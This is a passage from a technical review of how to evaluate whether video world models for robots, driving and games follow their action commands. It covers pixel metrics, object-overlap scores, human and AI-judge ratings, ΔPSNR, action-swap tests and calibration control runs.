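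The result of a pixel comparison also depends on which region of the frame it covers. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven robot world models with real executions of the same commands and found that a rollout can reproduce the arm's motion accurately and still get the object's motion or the outcome wrong. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the model shows a successful grasp. A score computed only on the arm would hardly change because of this mistake, so *WorldOracle* scores the manipulated objects as well. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) reports PSNR separately for the arm and for moving objects. It counts an object as moving if its centre shifts by at least a quarter of the square root of its area.

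No mask helps if the action is predictable from the scene, because a model that ignores the command will still put the arm in the right place.

### PSNR and the action information inside a model

*What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares PSNR with how well a small network could recover a robot's action from a model's latents, its internal features. The actions came from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and each had seven numbers for movement, rotation and the gripper. It scores the recovery with R², which is negative when the estimates are worse than always guessing the average.

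Five of the trained models had PSNRs between 19.96 and 20.63 dB, but their R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.84. The three models with the highest PSNR had an R² of zero or below. They were two image autoencoders, which learn to compress and restore pictures, and a diffusion model that received the action as input.

This study tests internal representations, not whether rollouts follow commands. Many of the networks do not generate video, so Yeom and colleagues had to attach a separate decoder to obtain a PSNR for them. A low R² also does not show that a model ignores its action. The diffusion model had an R² of 0.26 without action input and −0.32 with it. Yeom and colleagues suggest that a model that receives the action directly may have less need to store it in its visual features.

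The R² values also depend heavily on which tasks are tested. The main comparison used only four held-out tasks. For V-JEPA 2, one of the video networks, R² before any further training was 0.449 on those four and −0.006 on all 26 tasks. Yeom and colleagues call the comparison with PSNR descriptive, since the networks also differed in data and design.

A more controlled comparison used the paper's own diffusion model, in a version without action input. Adding a small training penalty for unrecoverable actions raised R² from 0.43 to 0.60, while the PSNR of the model's rollouts fell only from 19.18 to 19.07 dB. PSNR is therefore a poor guide for choosing features for a robot policy, but these results are only indirect evidence about whether a model follows its actions.

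### How a model that moves less can look better

*Action Forcing* provides evidence from rollouts. It trained a model on video from small rovers driving through cities, with commands to drive forwards or backwards and to steer. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated the motion in the generated video, and the model was penalized when that motion was wrong. The paper also trained a version without the critic.

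The test gave each model 32 starting scenes and eight directions of travel, and each rollout lasted six seconds. Most of these commands have no recording to compare against, so the paper used checks that need no reference video instead of PSNR. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that failed each check. Geometric corruption means distorted or implausible structures, and relocation means that the scene turns into a different place.

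| Model | Did not follow command | Geometric corruption | Relocation | Loss of fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3 | 17 | 20 | 16 |
| Without critic | 88 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Without AdaLN | 58 | 11 | 30 | 53 |
| minWM | 36 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 1 | 71 | 96 | 9 |

Removing the critic left the model with almost no ability to follow commands, and it failed 88% of them. Fine detail also got worse, but geometric corruption fell from 17% to 2% and relocation from 20% to 5%. Someone who looked only at those last two measures would choose the model without the critic.

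This is probably because the model's video showed less movement. When a rover drives for six seconds, new walls and pavements come into view, and the model has to generate them from scratch. If the rover hardly moves, the model can keep redrawing the starting frames. The geometry and relocation checks compare the video with those frames, so a nearly still video passes easily.

minWM, a model from another group, fits this explanation. It had few geometric faults, and 84 of its 87 failures to follow a command were rollouts that stayed almost still. Matrix-Game 2.0 followed nearly every command but usually ended up somewhere that no longer looked like the same place.

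Poor control does not always improve the picture. Relocation and loss of detail both increased in the version without AdaLN, one of the two routes by which the action enters the network. This model moved in 78% of rollouts when told to stay still, compared with 3% for the version without the critic. A model that ignores commands may therefore look better if it stands still than if it wanders. *Action Forcing* did not vary the amount of motion separately, so its results do not show how much of the effect comes from stillness.

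PSNR has the same weakness when the camera is fixed. Suppose a model only repeats the starting frame. The table and walls match the recording except for camera noise, which gives an MSE of, say, 0.0002. If the gripper should have moved and the mistake again adds 0.0004 to the MSE, the PSNR is 32.2 dB, more than 8 dB above the faithful model in the first example. A tester can calculate this repeated-frame PSNR for the actual test clips and report it beside each model's PSNR. If a model does not beat it, the model's PSNR is not evidence that it predicts motion.

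*Action Forcing* deals with the trade-off by counting a rollout as legitimate only if it follows the command and passes all the quality checks. Averaging the separate scores would let a still picture's high quality scores make up for a missed command.

### Comparing where things are

Another approach is to compare the positions and shapes of objects instead of their pixels. Bagchi, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Walk through Paintings*, introduced the Structural Consistency Score (SCS) for this purpose. The tester picks out parts of the scene in the first frame, such as a house, a tree or a cup that the robot handles. A segmentation program then follows each one through the generated video and the reference video, marking the pixels it covers. The score is the average overlap:

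SCS = average over objects and frames of (area in both masks) / (area in either mask)

Identical masks score 1 and masks that do not overlap score 0. Bagchi and colleagues report the score as a percentage. They leave out frames in which nothing from the starting view remains visible, because the model has no information about what lies beyond that view.

The formula does not use colour or texture, but the segmentation program still has to find the objects in imperfect pictures. Bagchi and colleagues tested how well it does this by adding noise to frames. Even at a PSNR of 16.5 dB, the program's masks had an average overlap of 0.93 with the correct ones.

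The experiment compared four models on recordings of a robot driving outdoors. The results below are for the sixteenth predicted frame. DreamSim, like LPIPS, is a learned measure of visual difference, and lower scores are better for both.

| Model | LPIPS | DreamSim | SCS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2B | 0.33 | 0.10 | 47.5 |
| Wan-14B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 49.7 |
| SVD | 0.39 | 0.17 | 55.2 |
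| Navigation World Models | 0.45 | 0.19 | 33.4 |

Navigation World Models ranked last on all three measures, but the order of the other models depended on the measure. SVD's pictures matched the recordings less closely than Cosmos-2B's and Wan-14B's did, but its objects were closer to the right places.

In another experiment, Bagchi and colleagues gave Cosmos-2B one summary of the actions for the whole clip, instead of applying each action to its own frames. SCS fell from 27.0 to 14.9, while DreamSim hardly changed, going from 0.19 to 0.20. LPIPS also worsened, but proportionally less than SCS, from 0.40 to 0.46. These comparisons show that SCS measures something different from appearance. They do not establish how accurately it measures action faithfulness, because Bagchi and colleagues support the claim that it does so with example rollouts, not with an independent measure of the actions.

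The overlap formula is also much stricter with small objects. If an object of width w shifts sideways by d, with d no greater than w, the overlap is

(w − d) / (w + d)

Shifting a 20-pixel-wide cup sideways by 10 pixels reduces its overlap score (intersection over union) to 0.33, while the same shift reduces the score of a 200-pixel-wide house only to 0.90. Once the cup has moved by its full width, its score is 0 and stays there however much farther the cup moves.

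Averaging over objects that should stay still can bring back the problem of the static background. Suppose the robot pushes one of five objects on a table. If the model gets that object completely wrong but correctly keeps the other four still, SCS is still 0.8. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* therefore reports separate scores for the arm and for moving objects, as well as an average over all objects except the robot. *WorldLine* measures overlap only for the robot and only in the head camera's view, because wrist cameras move with the arm and often show only part of it.

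*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) compares motion directly, using optical flow, an estimate of each pixel's movement between frames. One of its two measures averages the movement error over the whole frame. If 1% of the pixels should move by 10 pixels and the model shows no motion, the average error is only 0.1 pixel. The other measure compares directions of movement, but only at pixels that move in both videos, so it excludes an arm that wrongly stays still. A tester who uses it also needs to check how much of the expected motion appears.

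## What human raters and AI judges can tell

Human preference is the last of the five usual scores. If a robot arm is commanded to move right and the video shows it moving left, a rater who doesn't know the command can't detect the error. The rater can judge only whether the video is plausible, such as whether the arm looks solid and moves smoothly. Human preference therefore has the same limitation as FVD, and the proof given for FVD applies to any judgment that depends on the video alone.

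A vote between the coin-flipping gripper model and the faithful one is therefore expected to end in a tie. The coin-flipping model wins if its pictures are slightly sharper.

### Designing the test

The simplest remedy is to show raters the command. *StrideWorld* (2026), a benchmark for models that a user steers through a scene, prints the commands beneath each video, highlights the current step and requires raters to watch the whole clip before they answer. This works for key presses, because anyone can read "forward, then left". But a robot command may be seven numbers per time step, which a rater cannot picture.

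Raters can compare a robot rollout with a reference video instead of the command. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) showed each rollout next to a simulator's video of the same actions, and three annotators rated all 750 rollouts from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant that the robot did not follow the reference motion, however good the video looked. A 3 meant that the robot moved correctly, even if its surroundings responded differently, and a higher score required both to match. The ratings were then averaged, and a mean of 3 counted as following. Ratings of 2, 2 and 5 would therefore pass, although two of the three annotators saw a failure. Using a majority vote avoids this problem.

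Raters also need a specific question. In one study, *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* asked raters which video better matched the reference in both appearance and the end state of play, so a single answer combined both judgments. A second study asked only which clip better followed the reference actions. It applied the actions from one clip to the starting frame of another, which kept the start and appearance fixed while the actions differed.

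Other groups ask raters two questions about the same video. For *UniAction* (2026), 100 participants rated action following and visual quality separately. For *DisCo* (2026), 30 people compared videos that different models generated for the same action. DisCo's model won 65.5% of the votes on action following and 73.7% on smoothness, a difference that a single overall vote would have hidden. A rater who likes a video may still score it higher on both questions, but giving the questions to different raters reduces this risk.

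The last choice is whether to show raters single videos or pairs. In *StrideWorld*, raters watched single videos of completed routes and called 46 good and 16 bad. Given one good and one bad video, the benchmark's automatic score ranked the good one higher 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *StrideWorld* attributes this modest agreement to raters judging whether the camera moved steadily, because a single video does not show where the route should have ended.

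Pairs like DisCo's, which compare two models given the same action, show which model is better, but both might be following the action poorly. To test whether the action affects the video at all, raters can compare two videos from one model that have the same start but different actions.

Raters disagree even when the question is clear. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, 11 people gave 544 ratings of action following on 100 clips. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.594, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A tester therefore needs several raters per clip.

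### DriveGAN's two questions

*DriveGAN* (Kim, Philion and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to have human raters judge actions separately from visual quality. Its model learned from video to simulate driving and indoor navigation, with speed and turning as the actions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared its videos with those of earlier models on 300 test sequences from each of three datasets. They marked which video had better visual quality and which was more consistent with the actions.

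Workers preferred DriveGAN on both questions in all three datasets. On the indoor dataset, they strongly preferred its pictures even though GameGAN, an earlier model, had a better FVD (311.4 against 360.0). Because workers preferred DriveGAN in every case, the results don't show whether they judged the two questions separately.

The automatic scores for real driving show that the answers can differ. The action error below comes from an inverse dynamics model, a network trained on real video to estimate actions from frames.

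| Model | FVD (lower is better) | Action error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveGAN | 518.0 | 0.412 |
| World Model, modified | 591.7 | 0.885 |
| GameGAN | 801.0 | 0.638 |
| SAVP | 977.9 | 0.645 |

The modified World Model, an older design that uses DriveGAN's image features, had the second-best FVD and the worst action error of the six models tested. Asking raters to compare it with SAVP would be a better check on their judgment, because they ought to prefer the World Model for its pictures and SAVP for its response to the actions.

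### Telling generated clips from real ones

Some studies ask people only to pick out the real video. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes GameNGen, a model trained to generate the shooting game DOOM in response to key presses. Ten raters saw 130 short clips of the simulation side by side with the real game. They identified the real game 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% of the time with 3.2-second clips. In another 150 comparisons, using three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they did no better than chance, at 50%.

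This test measures whether a few seconds of video look like DOOM. The raters had no reason to consider which keys the player had pressed. If the player pressed "left" and the model turned the view right as smoothly as the real game does, the clip would still pass.

A subtler fault would also go unnoticed. Valevski and colleagues warn that GameNGen may make an enemy appear when the player shoots repeatedly, because in its training data the player usually shot when enemies were present. Shooting should not create an enemy, but the video would still look normal because enemies regularly come into view in DOOM.

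GameNGen responds to keys well enough for people to play it. A player knows which command they gave and can try unusual ones, so informal play is a better test of whether the model follows actions than the clip test was.

*NeuralOS* (2025), which simulates a computer desktop, matched its clips more closely by using the same sequence of user inputs for each generated clip and its real counterpart. Raters' accuracy was still close to chance after the researchers cropped out the bottom tenth of the screen, where flickering counters could reveal which clip was generated. Matching the inputs lets a rater notice that two clips differ, but the rater also needs to see the inputs to know which clip responded correctly.

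### What a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings means

*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) combines 22 measures of robot videos into a benchmark. The models received a starting image and a written instruction, not motor commands. Fifteen experts rated more than 1,200 real and generated videos, and the benchmark's overall score correlated at 0.93 with their ratings.

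The experts scored each video from 1 to 5 on video quality, instruction understanding, physical law and planning, then added the four scores. Under the scoring rules, a video in which nothing moves gets 1 for instruction understanding and 1 for planning, but 5 for physical law because it violates no physical laws. If the picture is excellent, the total is 12 out of 20.

The instruction rating depends only on whether the video shows the goal being reached, which would be a problem in a test with motor commands. If the commands move the gripper past the cup, a faithful video shows a miss and scores 1 for "pick up the cup". A model with an optimism bias, which shows success where the action should fail, scores 5.

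The 0.93 correlation is also partly a product of fitting. For most of the measures, Fan and colleagues converted raw values into scores using the formula whose scores correlated best with human ratings on a development set. That is a reasonable way to build a substitute for raters, but it makes the correlation weaker as independent evidence.

In one of two further tests, 13 participants tried to tell real videos from generated ones. The rate at which they mistook a model's videos for real ones correlated more strongly with the model's video quality score (0.874) than with its overall score (0.679).

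In the machine test, an inverse dynamics model estimated the actions from each video, and a real robot executed them on nine tasks. With real recordings as input, this succeeded 90% of the time. With generated videos, the results were much lower:

| Model | Overall score | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hailuo | 52.55 | 2.47% |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 50.74 | 18.52% |
| WoW-wan | 47.66 | 40.74% |
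| Cosmos-Predict2 | 44.40 | 8.64% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 41.93 | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | 41.18 | 0% |
| CogVideoX | 40.12 | 0% |
| Kling | 37.93 | 9.88% |

Hailuo had the highest overall score and was among the best at fooling people, but its videos almost never led to a successful execution. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.37. The machine test measures whether a video contains a motion the robot can use to do the task. It does not measure action faithfulness either, since the models had no motor command to follow.

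*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using 70 annotators and 3,500 videos. Its overall video score correlated at 0.825 with human judgement, but at only 0.360 with a simulated robot's success when it acted on the models' predictions.

A score that agrees with human preferences can stand in for the raters on the questions they answered. If the raters never compared the video with a motor command, that agreement doesn't show that the score can tell whether the video follows the command.

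### AI judges that read a few frames

A vision-language judge is an AI model that reads video frames and answers questions about them. It usually receives a few evenly spaced frames and a written task. The table shows the effect of this sampling for a ten-second clip in which the gripper touches an object for 0.2 seconds at a random moment.

| Judge | Frames per video | Gap between frames | Chance that a frame shows the contact |
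|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues, task success | 5 | 2.5 s | 8% |
| *RoboAlign-R1* | 8 | 1.4 s | 14% |
| *OSCAR* (2026) | 32 | 0.32 s | 62% |

*RoboAlign-R1* acknowledges that its judge may miss momentary contact, and *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) adds that sparse frames can miss a task that finishes late. Sparse frames can also hide timing errors. With eight frames, the judge gets consecutive frames at 2.9 and 4.3 seconds, so a gripper that closes at 3 seconds looks the same as one that closes at 4. The judge can also miss errors of size, such as an arm that swings too far and returns before the next frame. *WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) runs a public side-by-side vote between models but measures response delay separately.

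More frames would not make the written command more precise. "Push the cup to the right" describes both a 4 cm push and a 10 cm push, along many paths and at many speeds. A motor command specifies much more. In *WorldArena*, a vision-language judge gave Veo 3.1, a general video generator, 0.93 out of 1 for following instructions, the best of 14 models, but Veo scored 0.12 for matching the recorded arm's path. CtrlWorld, which receives robot actions, scored 0.73 for instructions and 0.48 for path. Veo received only text, so its different path was not necessarily a mistake. But a high mark from the judge is weak evidence that a model would reproduce a particular motion.

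*OSCAR* checked its judge, GPT-5, against human labels on 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. The two agreed on 78. The judge rarely labeled a failure as a success, but it missed about a third of the successes. This check used real video, so it does not show how accurate the judge is on generated video, which can be distorted. The judge also receives only the task and the frames, so it cannot detect when a world model shows success after motor commands that should have failed.

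Asking a judge specific questions helps it catch some faults. *WBench* (2026) asks its judge five yes-or-no questions, including whether the subject stayed idle, which catches a frozen video, and whether details such as the target object were correct. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because judges given the same frames and instructions can make the same mistakes. *RoboGaze* (2026), whose judge lists visible faults, warns that an empty list does not show that a robot could execute the motion.

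### A rating test for an action-ignoring model

The following test asks raters to match videos to commands:

1. Choose 100 starting scenes and, for each, two commands with visibly different real effects, such as pushing a cup left and pushing it right. Include commands that the training data seldom contain for that scene.
2. Generate one rollout for each command with the same model. Show the two videos side by side at full speed, in random order and without the model's name.
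3. Show both commands, as keys or arrows for a game and as reference videos for a robot. Ask which video belongs to which command, and require an answer.
4. Use five raters per pair and count the majority answer.
5. Mix in pairs of real recordings. If raters cannot match those, the commands are too hard to read.
6. In a separate session, show each rollout beside its own reference and ask about the size and timing of the motion, for the robot and for the objects it touches.

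An action-ignoring model gets 50% right on average in the matching test, however good its pictures are, because each of its two videos could equally well have come from either command. A faithful model scores about as well as the real recordings, and a model that reverses commands scores close to zero. If a model follows the command in a fraction f of the scenes and raters have to guess in the rest, the expected share of correct answers is

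f + (1 − f)/2

A score of 65% therefore corresponds to following the command in 30% of scenes. With 100 pairs, a model that ignores actions has about a 4% chance of getting 59 or more right. A model that pushes the cup 4 cm instead of 10 cm can still get every match right, and only the comparison with the reference in step 6 will show the shortfall.

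## Changing only the action and measuring the response

A rater who matches two videos to two commands is carrying out a small intervention test, since the start stays fixed and only the action differs. A program can run the same test on thousands of clips and measure the size of the change:

1. Choose a starting scene and two or more actions, including unusual ones, as in the matching test.
2. Keep everything else the same: the starting frames, any text instruction, the sampling settings and the random seed, which fixes the noise the generator starts from.
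3. Generate one rollout for each action.
4. Measure the difference between the rollouts, in pixels or, better, in the positions of the gripper and the objects.
5. Repeat with other seeds and scenes, and average.
6. Where a recording or a simulator shows what each action really does, compare the model's change with the real one.

The coin-flipping gripper shows why both commands need the same seed. The model's noise decides whether the gripper moves 10 units left or 10 units right. With different seeds, the two rollouts end 20 units apart half the time and in the same place otherwise, so the average difference is 10 units. A faithful model's average is 20, so the coin-flipping model seems to respond half as strongly, even though the command has no effect. With a shared seed, its difference is 0.

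A shared seed can also mislead, because a small change in the input may tip a generator from one outcome to another. Suppose "right" moves the gripper right under some seeds and left under others, and "left" always does the opposite. The two rollouts then differ by 20 units under every seed, yet over many seeds each command leads left as often as right. By the definition used here, this model ignores actions. To catch it, a tester can generate each command with many seeds and calculate

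average distance between rollouts of different actions − average distance between rollouts of the same action

using a different seed for every rollout. The result is 20 − 0 = 20 for the faithful model and 10 − 10 = 0 for this one. The same calculation works for a commercial model that does not let users set the seed.

### Genie's ΔPSNR

An early score of this kind came with Genie, the game model that learned its controls from unlabelled video. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, generated each test clip twice from the same start. The first version used the latent actions that a network had inferred from the recording. The second used random ones, drawn from the model's eight possible codes. The score is

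ΔPSNR = PSNR(x, x̂) − PSNR(x, x̂′)

where x is a recorded frame, x̂ is the frame generated with the inferred actions and x̂′ is the frame generated with random actions. They reported it for the fourth frame, less than half a second into the clip, so it does not cover slower effects such as where a pushed object comes to rest.

In the earlier pixel example, a misplaced gripper lowered PSNR from 23.98 to 23.57 dB. With two equally likely actions, a random action is the right one half the time:

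| Gripper model | PSNR, recorded action | Average PSNR, random action | ΔPSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.98 | 23.77 | +0.2 |
| Coin-flipping | 23.77 | 23.77 | 0 |
| Reversing | 23.57 | 23.77 | −0.2 |

Unlike a plain difference between rollouts, ΔPSNR has a sign, so it separates the reversing model from the faithful one. It is also less affected by using different seeds. With different seeds, the coin-flipping model gains or loses 0.41 dB on some clips, but the average is still 0, with a standard error of about 0.03 dB over 100 clips.

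The random actions need to differ often from the recorded ones. If 95% of the recorded commands are "right" and the tester draws the random ones from the same mix, the random and recorded commands differ in only 9.5% of clips, and the faithful model's gain shrinks to 0.04 dB. Drawing each of the two possible commands half the time restores the gain to 0.2 dB.

Bruce and colleagues found that FVD and ΔPSNR could rank designs differently. On platform games, a version that inferred its actions from compressed frames had a slightly better FVD than one that used the original pixels (38.8 against 40.1) but a lower ΔPSNR (1.33 against 1.91 dB). In another comparison, two versions had almost the same ΔPSNR (1.39 and 1.37 dB) but FVDs of 114.5 and 272.7.

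ΔPSNR, like PSNR, is more sensitive to the same change in error when a model renders accurately. If the faithful gripper model had a rendering error of 0.0004 instead of 0.004, its ΔPSNR would be 1.5 dB instead of 0.2 dB, even though it would follow its commands no better. A tester who compares models of different quality should also report the difference in mean squared error, which is 0.0002 in both cases.

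This affects how to read a result in *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (Kazemi, Savov and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilt Genie and trained a variant that receives the player's true actions in CoinRun, a platform game. When trained on data from an agent that pressed buttons at random, the model had a ΔPSNR of 0.70 dB. After further training on data from an agent that had learned to play, its ΔPSNR was 1.89 dB, about 2.7 times as high. But PSNR also rose, from 31.66 to 34.44 dB. If those averages also hold for the fourth frame, the difference in squared error grew by a factor of only about 1.6.

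Training data need variety in both actions and situations. The random agent's button presses were as varied as possible, but it rarely got past the start of a level, so the model trained on its play saw few situations. The test clips also came from the trained agent, which favoured the model that had learned from that agent's play. The result therefore need not contradict the earlier finding that skilled demonstrations teach a model little about what actions do.

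A video world model can produce good images while barely responding to actions. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (Savov, Kazemi et al., 2025) reports that a model trained from scratch on Super Mario Bros had a PSNR of 34.00 dB but a ΔPSNR of only 0.09 dB. The game's small character keeps ΔPSNR low for any model, but a model pretrained on many other games reached 0.57 dB after training on the same Mario data, so the game alone does not explain the 0.09 dB result.

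### When the action code contains part of the answer

Genie infers its latent actions from the same recording that the test uses as its reference. The network infers each action from the frames on either side of it, so the code can also carry information about the second frame's appearance, such as a change in lighting or an object coming into view. This information helps the model redraw the reference, and random codes don't provide it, so ΔPSNR rises even though the information has nothing to do with control. Genie has only eight codes, so at most three bits can leak per frame. Many later models use codes made of dozens of continuous numbers, which can carry far more.

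*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a leak in DreamDojo's latent actions. Codes for different kinds of action within one recording were more alike than codes for the same kind of action in different recordings. The paper's training method, CD-LAM, reduced the gap in average similarity from 0.151 to 0.014.

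One way to expose a leak is to apply the codes from one clip to a different scene, where information about the first clip's appearance is useless. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *OnlyAct* and measured whether the pixels in the new video moved in the same direction as in the source clip (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). They tested two models on SpatialVID, a set of videos with a moving camera. When each model reconstructed the clip its codes came from, the one with DreamDojo-style codes had a higher PSNR than the one with OnlyAct's codes, 16.40 against 16.10 dB. In new scenes, the model with OnlyAct's codes had the higher direction score, 0.608 against 0.480.

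They also trained a version without any action input, which serves as a baseline. On one set of driving clips, its direction score was 0.398, probably because cars mostly drive forwards, so OnlyAct's 0.603 on those clips is less impressive than it looks.

When true actions are available, the simplest solution is to use them for ΔPSNR, as Kazemi and colleagues did. Key presses and motor commands contain no image data from future frames.

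### Shuffled, zero and borrowed actions

Random actions are only one possible replacement. Cao, Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ShadowDancer*, tested a model that copies the motion in a demonstration video into a new scene. The model receives a sequence of action codes and also the demonstration video itself. They replaced the codes with those of another clip, or kept the codes but shuffled their order in time. They then measured the change in PSNR against the correct video:

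| Type of motion | Other clip's codes | Shuffled codes | Other clip's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person combat | −2.59 | −1.57 | −2.48 |
| Third-person action | −3.01 | −0.33 | −2.15 |
| Camera movement | −1.92 | −2.09 | −3.28 |
| Robot arm | −0.98 | −1.95 | −0.15 |
| Body motion | −0.53 | +0.19 | −0.79 |

Shuffling tests whether the model uses the timing of the actions. For third-person action, replacing the codes did great damage, so the model used them, but shuffling them barely affected PSNR. For body motion, shuffling made no real difference. Cao and colleagues explain that the demonstration video already shows the whole body motion, so the model can copy it from the video.

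They conclude that the codes carry the commanded action for four of the five types. The table supports this best for the robot arm. For the other three types, replacing the video also caused a loss of more than 2 dB. Each row uses only three or four pairs of clips, too few for a change of 0.2 or 0.3 dB to be reliable. The main lesson for a tester is to look for other inputs that could convey the motion to the model, such as a demonstration video or a text instruction, and to remove them or keep them neutral. Shuffling also does not change a constant command, such as a key held down throughout the clip.

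Wei and colleagues used two other replacements on robot models, keeping the first frame fixed. In the zero-action test the command is to stay still, so any movement is an error. In the target-action test the commands come from another video, and the robot should reproduce the movement in that video. They tracked points on the robot and the objects it handled, and measured in pixels how far their movement was from the expected one. Lower is better:

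| Model | Recorded actions | Zero action | Another video's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 12.63 | 10.71 | 24.36 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | 11.11 | 9.36 | 24.82 |
| CD-LAM, 2 billion | 8.24 | 5.03 | 22.55 |
| CD-LAM, 14 billion | 7.73 | 2.18 | 21.11 |

When the commands were to stay still, the robot in DreamDojo's videos still moved by about as much as the model's error under ordinary commands. The robot in CD-LAM's videos moved much less, but CD-LAM's error was still more than twice as large with commands from another video as with the recorded ones. Some of that difference may not come from the model, because even a real robot arm will not trace exactly the same path on the screen under the same commands if it starts in a different pose.

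The zero-action test is easy to run because it needs no recording of the outcome, but a model that always shows a still picture passes it, so the tester also needs a test in which something should move. The tester must also check what zero means for the controls being used. For commands that give a change in the gripper's position, zero means "stay". For commands that give joint angles, it can mean "move to the zero position", and for a car, zero acceleration means continuing at the same speed.

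### A large response can still be wrong

If a model moves a gripper in the opposite direction to each command, its video changes as much between two commands as a faithful model's does, so a tester also has to compare the movement with the commands. After fine-tuning three models on driving data, Li and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the commanded forward motion and the motion in each model's video. The correlations were 0.628, 0.722 and 0.928, while the three PSNRs were within 0.01 dB of each other. A rank correlation detects reversals, but it stays at 1 if every movement is half as large as it should be.

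*WorldSimProbe* tests scale by comparing the model with a simulator. Its local calibration suite starts from a successful robot trajectory and makes two altered copies, in which one number of the command is slightly off for a short period. One copy has a small change and the other a larger change in the same direction. The simulator and the model each produce all three videos, and the model uses the same seed for each. With D as the mean squared pixel difference between two videos, the ratio

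r = D(original, small change) / D(original, large change)

describes how the model's response grows with the size of the change. The simulator's ratio is r*. The score for each set of three videos is

r / r* if r ≤ r*
(1 − r) / (1 − r*) if r > r*

with negative values set to zero. A model whose video does not respond to the large change at all also gets zero. The average over all sets, multiplied by 100, is the reported score.

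Suppose a sharp-edged gripper shifts sideways by 4 pixels after the small change and by 10 pixels after the large one. If the gripper is at least 10 pixels wide, the number of changed pixels is proportional to the shift, so r* = 4/10 = 0.4.

| Model's shift, small change | Model's shift, large change | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
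| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4, wrong way | 10, wrong way | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The fourth and fifth rows show a limit of the score. Dividing one response by the other cancels the overall size and the direction, so a model that moves half as far as it should still gets a perfect score, as does one that moves in the wrong direction. *WorldSimProbe* relies on its other suites to detect those errors.

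The score also needs a baseline above zero. Suppose a model's video changes by a random amount that has nothing to do with the size of the change in the command. Half its ratios are then above 1 and score zero. If the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they average 0.5 whatever the simulator's ratio is, so the model scores about 25. The six models in the benchmark scored between 32.6 and 77.0:

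| Model | RoboTwin | ManiSkill | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 48.0 | 68.2 | 77.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 52.4 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| DreamDojo | 35.2 | 62.9 | 69.5 |
| IRASim | 49.4 | 62.3 | 54.0 |
| Cosmos-3-Nano | 35.2 | 32.6 | 67.3 |
| BWM | 38.9 | 44.7 | 48.9 |

The columns are three robot simulators, and each model was trained separately for each one. Cosmos-3-Nano is close to the random baseline on ManiSkill but does well on LIBERO, so a model's score on one simulator is weak evidence of how it will do in a new setting.

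In a case study on StackCube, a ManiSkill task in which a robot puts one cube on another, *WorldSimProbe* used an absolute measure instead. It increased the change in the command until the task failed and kept failing. This happened at a change of 0.05 in the simulator, 0.374 in LingBot-VA's videos (about 7 times as large), and 1.78 in Cosmos-3-Nano's (about 36 times as large). A policy with any error between 0.05 and 1.78 would seem to stack the cube in Cosmos-3-Nano when it would really fail.

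The model with the better calibration score on ManiSkill also had the more realistic failure point. This comparison covers only two models on one task, and the calibration suite used much smaller changes, of at most 0.02. But a failure point is easy to interpret, and it reveals the weak response in the fourth row of the gripper table, which the ratio does not.

### Control runs with known answers

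Before trusting any of these scores, a tester should run the evaluation on inputs for which the right result is known. Four such runs cover most mistakes:

| Control run | Difference between rollouts | ΔPSNR | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action and seed, twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last starting frame repeated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled actions | As large as usual | 0 | About 50 for a well-calibrated model |
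| Simulator video with added noise | The true difference | The highest attainable | 100 |

The first run measures numerical noise, because some hardware gives slightly different results each time. A response to a new action counts only if it is clearly larger than this noise.

Repeating the last starting frame can give a high PSNR and passes the zero-action test, but it should get nothing on the other measures.

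For the shuffled run, the tester replaces each clip's recorded actions with those of another clip and calculates ΔPSNR as if they were correct. Neither set of rollouts now has the correct actions, so ΔPSNR should be close to 0. If it is clearly positive, the random actions are probably degrading the image. Random numbers sent to a robot arm at every step produce jitter that the model never saw in training. If this jitter raises the rendering error from 0.004 to 0.0042, even a model that otherwise ignores actions scores 0.2 dB, as much as the faithful gripper. The tester can avoid this by using whole action sequences from other clips for both sets of rollouts. For the calibration score, the tester instead swaps the labels "small" and "large" in a random half of the sets.

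The simulator run gives the ceiling. In this run, the simulator's video of each action replaces the model's rollout, with noise added to match the model's error on the static background. Without the noise, the video would be identical to its reference and PSNR would be infinite. Every rollout from the same start should get the same noise, for the same reason that a model's rollouts share a seed. In the gripper example the ceiling is 0.2 dB, so a model that scores 0.1 dB reaches half the ceiling. It may follow the command in half the clips and ignore it in the rest, or move the gripper only part of the way in all of them. Plotting each clip's score will usually show which.

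## Recovering the action from the generated video

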